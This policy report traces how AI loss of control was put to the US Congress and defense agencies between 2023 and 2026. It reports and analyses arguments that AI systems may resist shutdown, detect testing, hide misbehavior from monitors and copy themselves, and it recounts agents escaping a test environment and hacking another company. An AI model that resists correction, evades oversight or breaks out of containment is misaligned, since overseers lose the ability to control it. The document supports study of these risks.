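# AI loss of control as a national-security threat: the case put to the US Congress and defense agencies, 2023 to 2026

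## What loss of control means and who in Washington was told about it

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is acting against their intentions. From 2023 on, AI researchers, company heads, government contractors and former employees of AI companies told members of the US Congress and security officials that this could happen with the most capable systems, and that Washington should treat it as a threat to the nation. The same members and officials were also warned that China might build the most powerful AI first. Both warnings could be true, but the first is a reason to restrain American developers and the second, at least on its face, is a reason not to.

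### Loss of control, weaponization and malfunction

In July 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a Senate Judiciary subcommittee examples of misuse, malfunction and loss of control (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). Misuse, or weaponization, is deliberate. A system that learned from molecular biology data to design medicines can also design a bioweapon if a bad actor asks for one. Malfunction is unintended harm, such as a loan-approval algorithm that treats people of color worse because of bias in its training data. Engineers can retrain such a system or switch it off, and it does not resist. In a loss of control, the system may resist. Someone gives it a goal, it works out that it cannot reach the goal if anyone turns it off, and when a person tries to do so, in Bengio's words, "a conflict may ensue."

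The distinction matters in practice because the remedy for one does little for the other. Screening customers may keep a weapon out of a terrorist's hands, but it doesn't help when a model works against an honest user. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also lists loss-of-control scenarios and weaponization by foreign adversaries as separate kinds of incident, according to Biometric Update's article *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

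The line between loss of control and malfunction is much less clear. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a study from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, collected definitions from laws, expert statements and research papers and found no consensus. Some definitions require that control be lost permanently. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, the action plan that the company Gladstone AI wrote for the State Department, reserve the term for a future system "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact." The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review that Bengio chairs, sets a slightly lower bar, requiring that control be impossible or extremely costly to regain. The European Union's Code of Practice, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*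 (2025), concerns humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model," whether or not they can regain it.

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that two congressmen introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, sets an even lower threshold. It covers any case, outside structured testing, in which a very large model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools and computers, with little supervision) might rewrite its own safety restrictions in pursuit of such a goal, and engineers might notice within the hour and shut it down. This would be a loss-of-control scenario under the bill, though it falls far short of Gladstone's definition.

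A low bar for calling something loss of control lets officials act early but risks what Stix and colleagues call "crying wolf," while a high bar may be met only when it is too late for officials to act. They propose a scale in which "deviation" covers harm below the economic threshold that the Department of Homeland Security uses for national-level events, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain at a cost, and "strict" loss of control means permanent catastrophe, up to human extinction. The definition was still unsettled in June 2026, when a policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called loss of control "poorly defined to date."

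### Why a system might resist correction

The argument behind the worry has three steps, and a skeptic can get off at any of them.

Loss of control starts with the system's goal. Developers train an AI system instead of writing out its behavior, and no training covers every circumstance. Bengio compared this to drafting a contract, which can't list everything a supplier must and must not do, so the supplier can follow its terms and still defeat its purpose. Small versions of this problem turn up in experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, without improving the answers.

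*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses instrumental convergence to explain why an AI agent might avoid correction. Resources, continued existence and freedom from interference are useful for nearly any goal, so a sufficiently goal-directed agent will tend to seek them, even if it has no fear of death or lust for power. An agent whose job is to fill warehouse orders and an agent whose job is to win at chess both fail if someone unplugs them. A system that answers one question and stops has little to protect, so the argument becomes strong only as developers build agents that pursue long tasks by themselves.

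The last step in the argument is that developers cannot reliably see any of this. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress at OpenAI before resigning and now leads a small research nonprofit, gave senators three reasons (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He said AI systems increasingly recognize when someone is evaluating them, so good behavior in a test will soon be poor evidence of good behavior elsewhere. Developers have also learned a lot by reading the "chain of thought," the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but they seem to be losing that source of information. He added that models are becoming so good at hacking that they might hide evidence of their own misbehavior.

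Together, the steps explain why Bengio thought it dangerous to wait for problems and then patch them. People tend to fix loopholes only after something has exploited them, and they may have few chances to get it right with a system more capable than its makers.

Uuk and colleagues examined 19 experimental studies of eight properties that a dangerous system might have, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself to other machines. They checked whether each experiment measured what it was supposed to measure and whether the result would carry over to real use. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible." This rating describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control, and most of the findings come from artificial set-ups. Deception had the broadest support, while the two studies of self-copying gave conflicting results. Two of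 the six researchers, Uuk and Koivula, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so those two had no obvious motive to understate the evidence.

One of their results fits poorly with Kokotajlo's testimony. On balance, the studies weighed slightly against models having situational awareness, meaning a grasp of what they are and whether they are being tested. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. The results probably differ partly because Uuk and colleagues covered systems only up to mid-2025. A bigger reason is that a quiz about a model's own nature cannot easily distinguish a model that understands its situation from one that has memorized facts about itself.

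Experts who reject the conclusion mostly say either that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. The second reply has some merit. Uuk and colleagues note that a system with the wrong goals may still be controllable if the safety measures around it are good enough, and that even a capable system with bad goals needs an opening, such as access to a power grid or cloud computers. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control in the severe sense. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents being tested had broken out and hacked another company.

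### Two official meanings of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all mental tasks. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best human experts in every field. Official documents do not clearly distinguish the two terms.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report to it every year, defined AGI in its 2024 report. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written by a member of the commission's staff, restates the definition as systems at least equal to human capabilities "across all cognitive domains," which would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." This combines two levels of capability, since a system could be as good as a person without surpassing the best people at everything. The second level is close to what Kokotajlo described to senators as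 superintelligence, AI "better than the best humans at everything, while also being faster and cheaper."

Gladstone's definition is narrower and more military. For Harris and colleagues, AGI can "outperform humans across all economic and strategically relevant domains," and their example is making practical long-term plans that are likely to work in the real world. The definition covers only tasks that a rival state would care about, and a general staff would care most about planning. Long-range planning is also one of the abilities a system would need to get around its overseers, so an ability that makes AGI valuable under this definition also makes it harder to control. The Commission's wording could make it easier to think of AGI as something to win. Luong ties China's own term, usually translated "general AI," to broad capability and goals such as factory productivity, without claiming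 that the systems equal human intelligence.

### What each venue can do

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings*, the formal purpose of every hearing is to gather information for the committee, which often uses it to shape legislation. A hearing changes no law itself, but it leaves a record that staff can consult when drafting bills. The U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), the printed record of the hearing at which Bengio testified, contains prepared statements by him and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, as well as a newspaper article that Hawley submitted about the workers who clean up ChatGPT. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) described his field as the problem of how to "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us."

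Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declined to appear at the September 2026 hearing on rogue AI, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Senators also receive private briefings, which leave no public record. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported plans for one that same month, with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the speakers.

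An agency that commissions a report does not have to follow its advice. The cover of the Gladstone plan carries a notice that its views are not those of the State Department or the US government. A congressional commission can make recommendations but not rules. The annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), however, becomes law and binds the Pentagon. Because Congress passes it every year, members often try to attach measures that would fail as separate bills.

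An executive order directs federal agencies and affects companies mainly through them. The next president can revoke it. Donald Trump revoked the Biden-era AI safety orders on his first day back in office, according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026).

### What the national-security label brings

The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, illustrates what treating loss of control as a national-security threat would mean in practice. It would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002 to give the Secretary of Homeland Security authority over AI shutdowns, in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence. After a serious incident, the Secretary could order a company to suspend or shut down its model. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force in the meantime,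 and defying it could bring penalties of $20 million a day. Nonpublic information the company handed over would be exempt from federal and state freedom-of-information laws.

So the label brings jurisdiction, speed and secrecy. Jurisdiction also helps explain why the "Rogue AI" hearing took place before a subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census, a venue recorded in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026). The hearing's subtitle was "Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks," and homeland security is the parent committee's business.

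Another attraction of the national-security argument is money. Bengio asked for investment on the scale of the space program or nuclear technology, both of which governments funded largely on security grounds. The Gladstone plan relied more on urgency. Harris and colleagues warned that AI was moving so fast that events could overtake ordinary policymaking, and they wanted the executive branch to put interim safeguards in place before Congress legislated.

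After 2025 there was also a political reason to present loss of control as a national-security threat, because the Trump administration disliked AI regulation but was receptive to national-security arguments. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, built its case on that difference. Its report *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) treats a potential loss of control as one of several dangers that a government committed to innovation must still prepare for. Political support for regulation remained limited, however. When Hawley called for new AI rules at the "Rogue AI" hearing, he was at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

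The government's testing center for AI models, part of the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since 2026. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the center's staff were informally reporting to a White House office, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) added that the center had stopped publishing its research. Neither story shows that presenting loss of control as a security threat caused either change. But that framing did bring the warning to officials who were already worried mainly about China, so a threat from an American company's product had to compete for their attention with one from a rival state.

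### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- 16 May 2023: Altman testifies before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee; Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) reprints the statement.
- 25 July 2023: Bengio and Russell testify before the same subcommittee, at a hearing listed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023).
- 26 February 2024: Gladstone AI completes its action plan for the State Department.
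- November 2024: The Commission sends Congress the annual report that contains its definition of AGI.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes the Biden-era AI safety orders.
- July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, which puts innovation and American leadership first.
- Autumn 2025: Hawley and Blumenthal introduce the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses that models escaped a test environment; DW reports that an agent broke into the startup Hugging Face to try to fulfill its task.
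- 23 July 2026: Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduce the AI Kill Switch Act.
- 30 September 2026: Kokotajlo and Painter testify at the "Rogue AI" hearing.

The people involved in these events hold four broad positions. Bengio, Kokotajlo and the Gladstone team want the government to impose binding rules on US developers. The Commission wants the United States to reach the most powerful AI before China does. A third group, which includes CNAS, wants both, arguing that a disaster would make America lose its lead. The rest either doubt the threat or accept that AI does harm but object to treating it as a security matter. Liu reported that senators at the "Rogue AI" hearing split over whether slowing AI would give China the lead.

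## The warnings to the Senate in 2023 and 2024

In 2023, witnesses at two hearings of the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law testified under oath and asked Congress to license AI developers. They differed in how much they based that request on the risk of losing control of AI, and most of the senators' questions were about other subjects. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley was its senior Republican.

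### Altman in May 2023

Blumenthal opened the hearing of 16 May 2023 by playing a speech that ChatGPT had written, read in an imitation of his voice by software trained on his floor speeches. He said Congress had acted too late on social media and listed the harms he feared from AI: disinformation, fraud, the harassment of women and, "perhaps the biggest nightmare," the loss of huge numbers of jobs.

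Altman told the subcommittee that government intervention would be critical as models grew more powerful, and he suggested licensing and testing requirements for models above a certain threshold of capability. His opening statement mentioned "serious risks" but did not describe a loss of control. Blumenthal then quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record, Blumenthal added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs." Altman responded about jobs, calling GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature" and predicting that better work would replace whatever it automated.

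Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, objected that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, that Altman had never told the senators what that fear was, and that it was "germane to find out." When Blumenthal let him respond, Altman began by saying that OpenAI had tried to be clear about the magnitude of the risks, and that jobs really mattered. Two months later, Bengio reminded the same subcommittee of Altman's message, which he remembered as a warning that if this technology goes wrong, it could go terribly wrong. Bengio's remark is in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a lightly edited record of the July hearing published by Tech Policy Press.

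O'Brien reported that Altman and Marcus wanted a regulator for AI, preferably an international one. Altman cited the United Nations' nuclear agency as a precedent. IBM's Christina Montgomery disagreed and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. She told the senators that "these systems are within our control today."

### Russell: forbid the behavior

The subcommittee met again on 25 July 2023, four days after the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. This time two of the three witnesses were professors, and one of them focused mainly on control. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* explains that for most of AI's history, engineers built systems out of parts they understood. With deep learning, they make quintillions of small adjustments to an enormous circuit until it performs well, and they cannot explain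 how the result works.

This worsens the difficulty that Bengio compared to drafting a contract. Russell called it the King Midas problem and pointed to social media algorithms, which are designed to maximize clicks and learn to manipulate users. With a language model, nobody knows what the objective is. The model learns to imitate human writing, and since people write in order to persuade, sell or seduce, Russell thought it might pick up those goals too. His example was Sydney, an early version of GPT-4 inside Microsoft's Bing search engine, which spent pages telling a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife. This is weak evidence, because a program can produce such text without having any goal, and Russell himself wrote that there is no way to find out what objectives these models have.

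He was also less certain than the other two witnesses that the danger was near. He thought more data and computing power alone were unlikely to produce AGI, and he listed three missing breakthroughs, including the ability to plan over long periods. But he would not count on a delay, because a breakthrough could come suddenly. In September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in a speech, and the next morning Leo Szilard read about it and conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

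Russell conceded that nobody knows how to write a safety test that would stop only the systems that threaten human existence. He proposed a list of forbidden behaviors, which a regulator could enforce without having to determine a system's goals. The list included self-replication, breaking into other computers, helping terrorists build biological weapons and defaming real people. A company whose system did any of these things would have to take it off the market immediately. The company would also need a proven way to shut down the system and every copy of it.

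Much of the proposal's appeal was that it would make companies spend their own money on understanding their systems, because a company could not sell a faulty product again until it had shown that the fault would never recur. Russell estimated that about $10 billion a month was going into AGI startups, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, and no agency could match that.

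A recall may come too late. It works when the defect appears while people can still withdraw the product, but Russell's own account includes systems that act to preempt human interference. He called his requirements necessary but not sufficient, and he also asked for licensing, a new federal agency, an international coordinating body and, eventually, computers that run only software with a proof of safety. The behaviors he listed were well chosen, though, because they included breaking into other computers, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers in 2026.

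### Bengio: license the developer

Bengio wanted the government to step in earlier. In his written testimony he named four conditions for major harm that governments could influence, and he proposed remedies for all of them. The conditions were who has access to a powerful system, whether its goals match its makers' intentions, how capable it is, and how much it can do in the world. Companies and individuals working with the most capable systems would need licenses, much as only a few carefully selected people may fly passenger jets. Developers would document their safety analysis before training and again before release, and independent auditors would check it. Developers would also register any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, an early version of the compute threshold. Governments could limit a system's access to the internet and other tools.

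Bengio's most drastic proposal was to impose strict requirements or bans on highly advanced systems built with methods that could lead them to develop their own goals, until there was clear evidence that the systems were safe. He gave the example of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. According to Russell, the final stage of ChatGPT's training was a form of reinforcement learning, so a regulator who read Bengio's proposal broadly could have applied it to ChatGPT's successors.

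Bengio answered doubts that software could hurt anyone by suggesting that a system with superhuman programming skills, an internet connection and a bank account could copy itself to other machines, make money through fraud, or pay people to do things for it. It is hard to rule out every one of these steps if such a system exists, so the argument depends largely on whether and how soon one will be built. Bengio had previously expected human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century, but he now thought it would take between a few years and a couple of decades. He was most worried that it would arrive within five years, because governments would probably need longer than that to prepare.

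Bengio told Blumenthal that the right rules might cut the probability of a "rogue AI" by a factor of a hundred, but he did not expect regulation to be enough. He did not explain how he reached this figure, and it is hard to see what data could support such an estimate. To address the remaining risk, he proposed a network of secure, nonprofit laboratories in several countries that would develop defenses against rogue systems, with some of the work classified. He wanted several countries involved because a democracy that had power over a superhuman AI might stop being one. He said the Group of Seven or the Five Eyes intelligence allies could start the network, but the safety rules would have to be agreed with China as well. His written testimony called for a worldwide treaty and a UN agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

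### Amodei: start with biological weapons

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. His *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) grouped AI risks by when they might arrive. It described bias, misinformation and threats to privacy as present risks. It warned that in two to three years AI might know enough science for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction, especially in biology. It treated difficulty in controlling autonomous systems as a long-term risk, without giving a date, that at the extreme could threaten "humanity as a whole."

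He based his forecast for the middle category on the trend in the power of AI systems, which he estimated by multiplying the number of chips used in training, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of algorithms was doubling about every year. Together these rates imply that power was growing roughly six- to twentyfold a year.

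Growth in inputs does not show when a model could help make a weapon, so Anthropic had also spent six months studying this with biosecurity experts. They found that existing models could fill in some of the steps that textbooks and Google leave out, though "incompletely and unreliably." Amodei extrapolated that models might fill in all of them within two to three years. He described the study only in outline and offered senators a private briefing, so the data behind his conclusion are not in the public record.

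He called this danger a grave threat to US national security. He also took the long-term risks seriously, and like Russell and Bengio he had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But he wrote that their "abstract and distant nature" made them hard to approach through policy, and that it might be best to address them indirectly, by working on nearer risks "that serve as practice for them."

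Once the law requires developers to test their models before release, regulators can add tests for other dangers. Amodei called testing a "scaffolding" and proposed that the same regime could measure whether autonomous systems were able to escape control. But methods for testing misuse only partly carry over to loss of control. A test for misuse checks whether a model will help a malicious person. A test for loss of control also has to work on models that recognize when they are being tested, and nothing learned from asking models about pathogens solves that problem. The risk was also closer than his written testimony implied. At the hearing he said truly autonomous models were more than two to three years away but "might not be a whole, whole lot more." OpenAI disclosed the escape of its agents almost exactly three years later, at the end of the period he had given for biological weapons.

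Amodei told Congress that the government should secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the finished models on company servers. He also said it should require new models to pass safety tests during development and before release, and fund research on testing methods through the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Amodei, who headed a company competing to develop AI, acknowledged that rigorous standards could lead to "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that this might be necessary.

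His first request was meant to make the second workable. If the United States kept advanced chips and models away from its adversaries, it would have "breathing room" to regulate its own companies without losing its lead. He also cited these adversaries to explain why Anthropic was building a technology it considered dangerous. If Americans gave it up, he argued, they would hand it to adversaries who did not share their values. His written testimony does not name China.

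### What the senators asked in July

Four senators questioned the witnesses, and only Blumenthal asked about AI systems acting on their own. In his opening remarks he described a device programmed to resist being turned off, and said he had concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency that would also invest in countermeasures. His first question, though, was about the 2024 election. Amy Klobuchar asked about deepfakes and telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy and the livelihoods of Nashville's musicians.

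Hawley began by asking "who controls this technology." He meant ownership, and he questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, which press reports put at $300 million and at least 10 percent. He feared a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI and became governments in themselves. Another senator at the same hearing was worried about control of the machines themselves.

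In the second round, Blumenthal imagined an AI that on its own might develop a pandemic virus, decide that Joe Biden should not be the next president, or contaminate Washington's water supply. Russell had described the worry in terms of badly specified goals, while Blumenthal's examples presented it as a homeland-security threat, similar to terrorism but without a human terrorist. He asked whether the law should require "safety brakes," a means of shutting a system down, and Amodei agreed. Amodei said that because the science of measurement was still immature, a system would probably pass its safety tests at least once and then turn out to be unsafe. But Blumenthal did not think a pause in AI development would happen, and he compared the industry to a gold rush.

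When Hawley turned to national security, he started from Amodei's first recommendation, on the supply chain. He asked where companies made the chips, whether Congress should ban components from China, and what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production. Amodei said he knew little about Chinese components and was more worried about someone stealing a finished model. Hawley concluded that the country needed to decouple from China quickly. He did not ask about the statement in Amodei's written testimony that a safety regime might have to slow American developers.

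In the summer of 2023, Blumenthal asked who America's closest competitors were. Russell, who had visited China the month before, named the United Kingdom first. He thought Americans had "slightly overstated" the Chinese threat because Chinese institutions were mostly building inferior copies of American systems, although they clearly intended to lead. No senator challenged his assessment.

The press mostly reported the warnings about weapons. Bloomberg's headline was *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons*, and Kasperowicz (2023) led with the same testimony for Fox News in *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns*. By contrast, *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, collected quotations about "global security risks" and put Amodei's testimony on biological attacks alongside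 Russell's citation of Alan Turing, who expected machines eventually to take control. Amodei had kept biological attacks and loss of control separate in his written testimony.

### The Homeland Security subcommittee, September 2023

The Judiciary subcommittee held another hearing that September, with a law professor and executives from Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. A hearing on 19 September before a Homeland Security subcommittee focused on threats revealed more about the security argument (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). All three witnesses had worked in government, and none worked as an AI developer.

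The chair, Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, said Congress had paid too little attention to catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps terrorists with unconventional weapons. She also wanted AI that "cannot easily behave in unexpected ways" and hardware that would run only safe systems, an idea close to Russell's. Mitt Romney, the senior Republican, said he was more terrified than hopeful and mentioned "enormous risks to humanity at large." He doubted that senators could draft the technical safeguards themselves and wanted to know whom to put in charge.

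Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a former Pentagon AI official, named cheap armed drones, engineered pathogens and forged media as his three main threats, and did not include loss of control. Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation came closer when he listed "progressively more general intelligence" among the dangers that AI could hasten, alongside biological, cyber and nuclear weapons. He concentrated on biology, where he feared a lone actor would eventually be able to start a pandemic that killed millions.

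Even so, Alstott's proposals resembled Bengio's. Under Alstott's plan, owners of computing clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips would report them to the government. Independent assessors would examine the largest models before, during and after training, and the government could hold back a model it judged unsafe. Alstott compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of rocket launches, and noted that no agency had clear authority over an AI that was predictably going to get millions of people killed. The resemblance supports Amodei's strategy, since an argument about pathogens led to proposals for most of the controls Bengio wanted for rogue AI.

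Dewey Murdick, who directed Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubted both parts of the warning, on biology and on superintelligence. He said the information barrier in biology was already extremely low, so chatbots changed less than people feared and screening orders for synthetic DNA deserved higher priority. Alstott disagreed, and told Hassan that RAND was comparing how quickly teams with and without AI could design a biological weapon. Murdick said no superintelligent system existed and "we do not really know how to build them," and he recommended monitoring. When Romney asked how much time there was, Murdick said delay was already a problem for collecting reports of present harms, but for something like Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, "I think we got some time there."

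Hassan asked Murdick about AI systems that might behave in unintended ways, such as those that might one day manage critical infrastructure. Murdick expected AI in the near future to work in teams with people and respond to their prompts, so he considered licensing the human operator, much as drivers are licensed, a sensible first step. That advice is more useful for a chatbot than for an agent that works for hours without supervision. Alstott's answer to a similar question is more relevant now. He recommended research on interpretability, meaning methods for looking inside a model to see how it makes decisions, and warned that these methods would fail if they did not keep pace with the models.

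Hassan asked Allen how much the United States depended on its allies to keep chipmaking equipment from China, and Allen said their cooperation was essential. He added that one Chinese memory-chip maker had reportedly employed 800 people full time to find substitutes for American technology, while the whole US export control agency had 300 staff. Allen also said that during his time at the Pentagon, the Defense Department had repeatedly asked the Chinese military to discuss ways of avoiding an accidental war involving AI, and China had refused every request.

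### Former insiders, September 2024

On 17 September 2024, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from people who had left the industry or studied it from outside. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) lists the witnesses as Helen Toner of Georgetown, Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI's technical staff, and David Evan Harris of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy. Toner had also been on OpenAI's board. In 2023 the senators had heard from Altman and Amodei, who were asking for regulation of products they were selling. Former employees have other biases, including some from old quarrels, but they no longer have to defend the company's next release.

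### Whose future

In the July 2023 testimony, the witnesses who put the most weight on loss of control also described the widest harm. Russell warned that AGI could lead to human extinction. Bengio described a range of risks, with threats to democracy and national security at one end and "loss of control over the course of humankind's future" at the other. The harm Amodei considered urgent was to the United States. Hawley's priorities were narrower still: American workers, children, consumers and national security.

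Some advocates of work on AI risk had earlier based their case on longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions. On this view, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction could do more good than almost anything else, because far more people may live in the future than are alive now. None of the witnesses at the July hearing made this argument, nor did Allen, Alstott or Murdick in September.

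None of the witnesses tried to count or value people who are not yet born, though a few of their phrases came near it. Bengio appealed to "our shared future," Russell feared finding "our species at a dead end," and Marcus had said in May that choices about AI could have effects for decades or even centuries. To convey the scale of the risk, Bengio quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who compared AI to a plane with 8 billion people on board, roughly everyone now alive, that experts could not agree was safe to land. The witnesses' forecasts ranged from a few years to a couple of decades, so the people at risk included the senators' own voters, and the witnesses did not need to invoke future generations to make the danger seem large.

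## The State Department-commissioned Gladstone plan

While witnesses were asking the Senate to license AI developers, the State Department was paying a small company, Gladstone AI, to work out what licensing might involve. The company's plan was more detailed than anything the 2023 witnesses proposed, and in places stricter. Harris and colleagues wanted a federal agency to have the power to license the makers of powerful models, and their example of how this might work included a ban on training models above a certain size.

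### A contract from the nonproliferation bureau

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who founded an AI company in 2016 and later sold it, became worried after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. In GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, an interview, Jeremie Harris said they expected the principle behind GPT-3 to radically accelerate AI. They began briefing US officials in 2021. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* (2024), many of the officials agreed that the risks were significant but said another team was responsible for them. Late in 2021, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, agreed to take the subject on.

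In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the bureau invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone, a four-person company, won the $250,000 contract. The State Department did not answer when TIME asked what it had decided.

Gladstone was assessing a danger that it had brought to the bureau's attention. That was not improper, but headlines about a "government-commissioned" warning made it sound more independent than it was. Edouard Harris insisted in a thread that the team had started with "concerns, but no preconceptions" and had looked for reasons to change its mind (quoted in *On the Gladstone Report*, a 2024 commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI).

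The work took thirteen months. The authors spoke to more than 200 people, including officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, staff of cloud computing companies, security experts, and formal and informal contacts at the leading AI companies. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that they also sought out skeptics and brought together weapons experts from across the US government to challenge their analysis and recommendations.

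They delivered the plan on 26 February 2024 and published it on 11 March. A State Department official confirmed the commission to CNN's Egan, in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, but repeated the disclaimer on the report's cover. A White House spokesperson responded by praising President Biden's executive order on AI and calling for bipartisan legislation, but did not endorse any of Gladstone's proposals. On the day of publication, the third author, Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, launched a political action committee called Americans for AI Safety. It aimed to get an AI safety law passed by the end of 2024, but Congress did not pass one by then.

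### Weapons, loss of control and a race between companies

The report's case for intervention starts with weaponization. TIME quoted its warning that advanced systems could design and even carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and could direct swarms of robots. Egan reported an example from a companion document in which someone types a one-line command to crash the North American electric grid and gets an answer good enough to do it, which no 2024 model came close to providing.

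The other danger the plan described was loss of control. It warned that AGI built with current techniques might be uncontrollable and might "behave adversarially to human beings by default," based on the instrumental convergence argument for why a system might resist shutdown. The plan treated loss of control as a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to give the system the goals its makers intended. Mowshowitz thought this understated the problem. He argued that even if alignment worked, people under competitive pressure would choose to build AI systems that seek power and would hand control to them step by step.

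According to the Gladstone plan, competition, mainly among American companies, makes both dangers worse. The first company to build AGI can expect to collect most of the profits, so every company has an immediate reason to go faster and no comparable reason to spend money on safety. Companies in a hurry also guard their work badly. Edouard Harris wrote that staff at one company had a running joke that their security was so poor they were doing more to advance the AI of America's adversaries than the adversaries were. A thief who copies a finished model can turn it into a weapon or lose control of it without paying to develop it.

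The contest with China therefore implies something different here than in Hawley's questions to Amodei. If China gets much of its AI from American companies, by copying or theft, regulating those companies protects the American lead. Mowshowitz drew this conclusion himself, writing that China got "almost all its AI abilities directly from the United States." That claim was too strong even in 2024, when Chinese companies were training capable models of their own, and it has become less accurate since.

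Harris and colleagues compared AI with nuclear weapons, writing that AGI could destabilize global security "in ways reminiscent of the introduction of nuclear weapons." They expected countries to race to build their own AI, with a growing risk of war and of accidents as deadly as weapons of mass destruction. The comparison suited a nonproliferation bureau, and much of the plan follows from it, including controls on a scarce ingredient and an international agency with inspection powers. In 2024 that ingredient was advanced chips, which only a few countries could make. But engineers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, while the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb has stayed about the same. Harris and colleagues conceded that if this trend went far enough, controlling computing power could become an impractical way to stop the spread of advanced AI.

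The Gladstone plan also had to make a case that security officials would listen to. Mowshowitz, commenting on its advice about diplomacy, wrote that almost everyone in national security can imagine only specific, concrete scenarios, and many only a foreign human enemy. He thought advocates therefore had to talk to them about weapons, although most of the risk lay in the AI systems themselves. The plan does put weaponization first, but it also discusses the other risks openly.

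### From interim safeguards to a treaty

The plan has five parts, called lines of effort. They are ordered so that each is supposed to allow more time for the ones after it.

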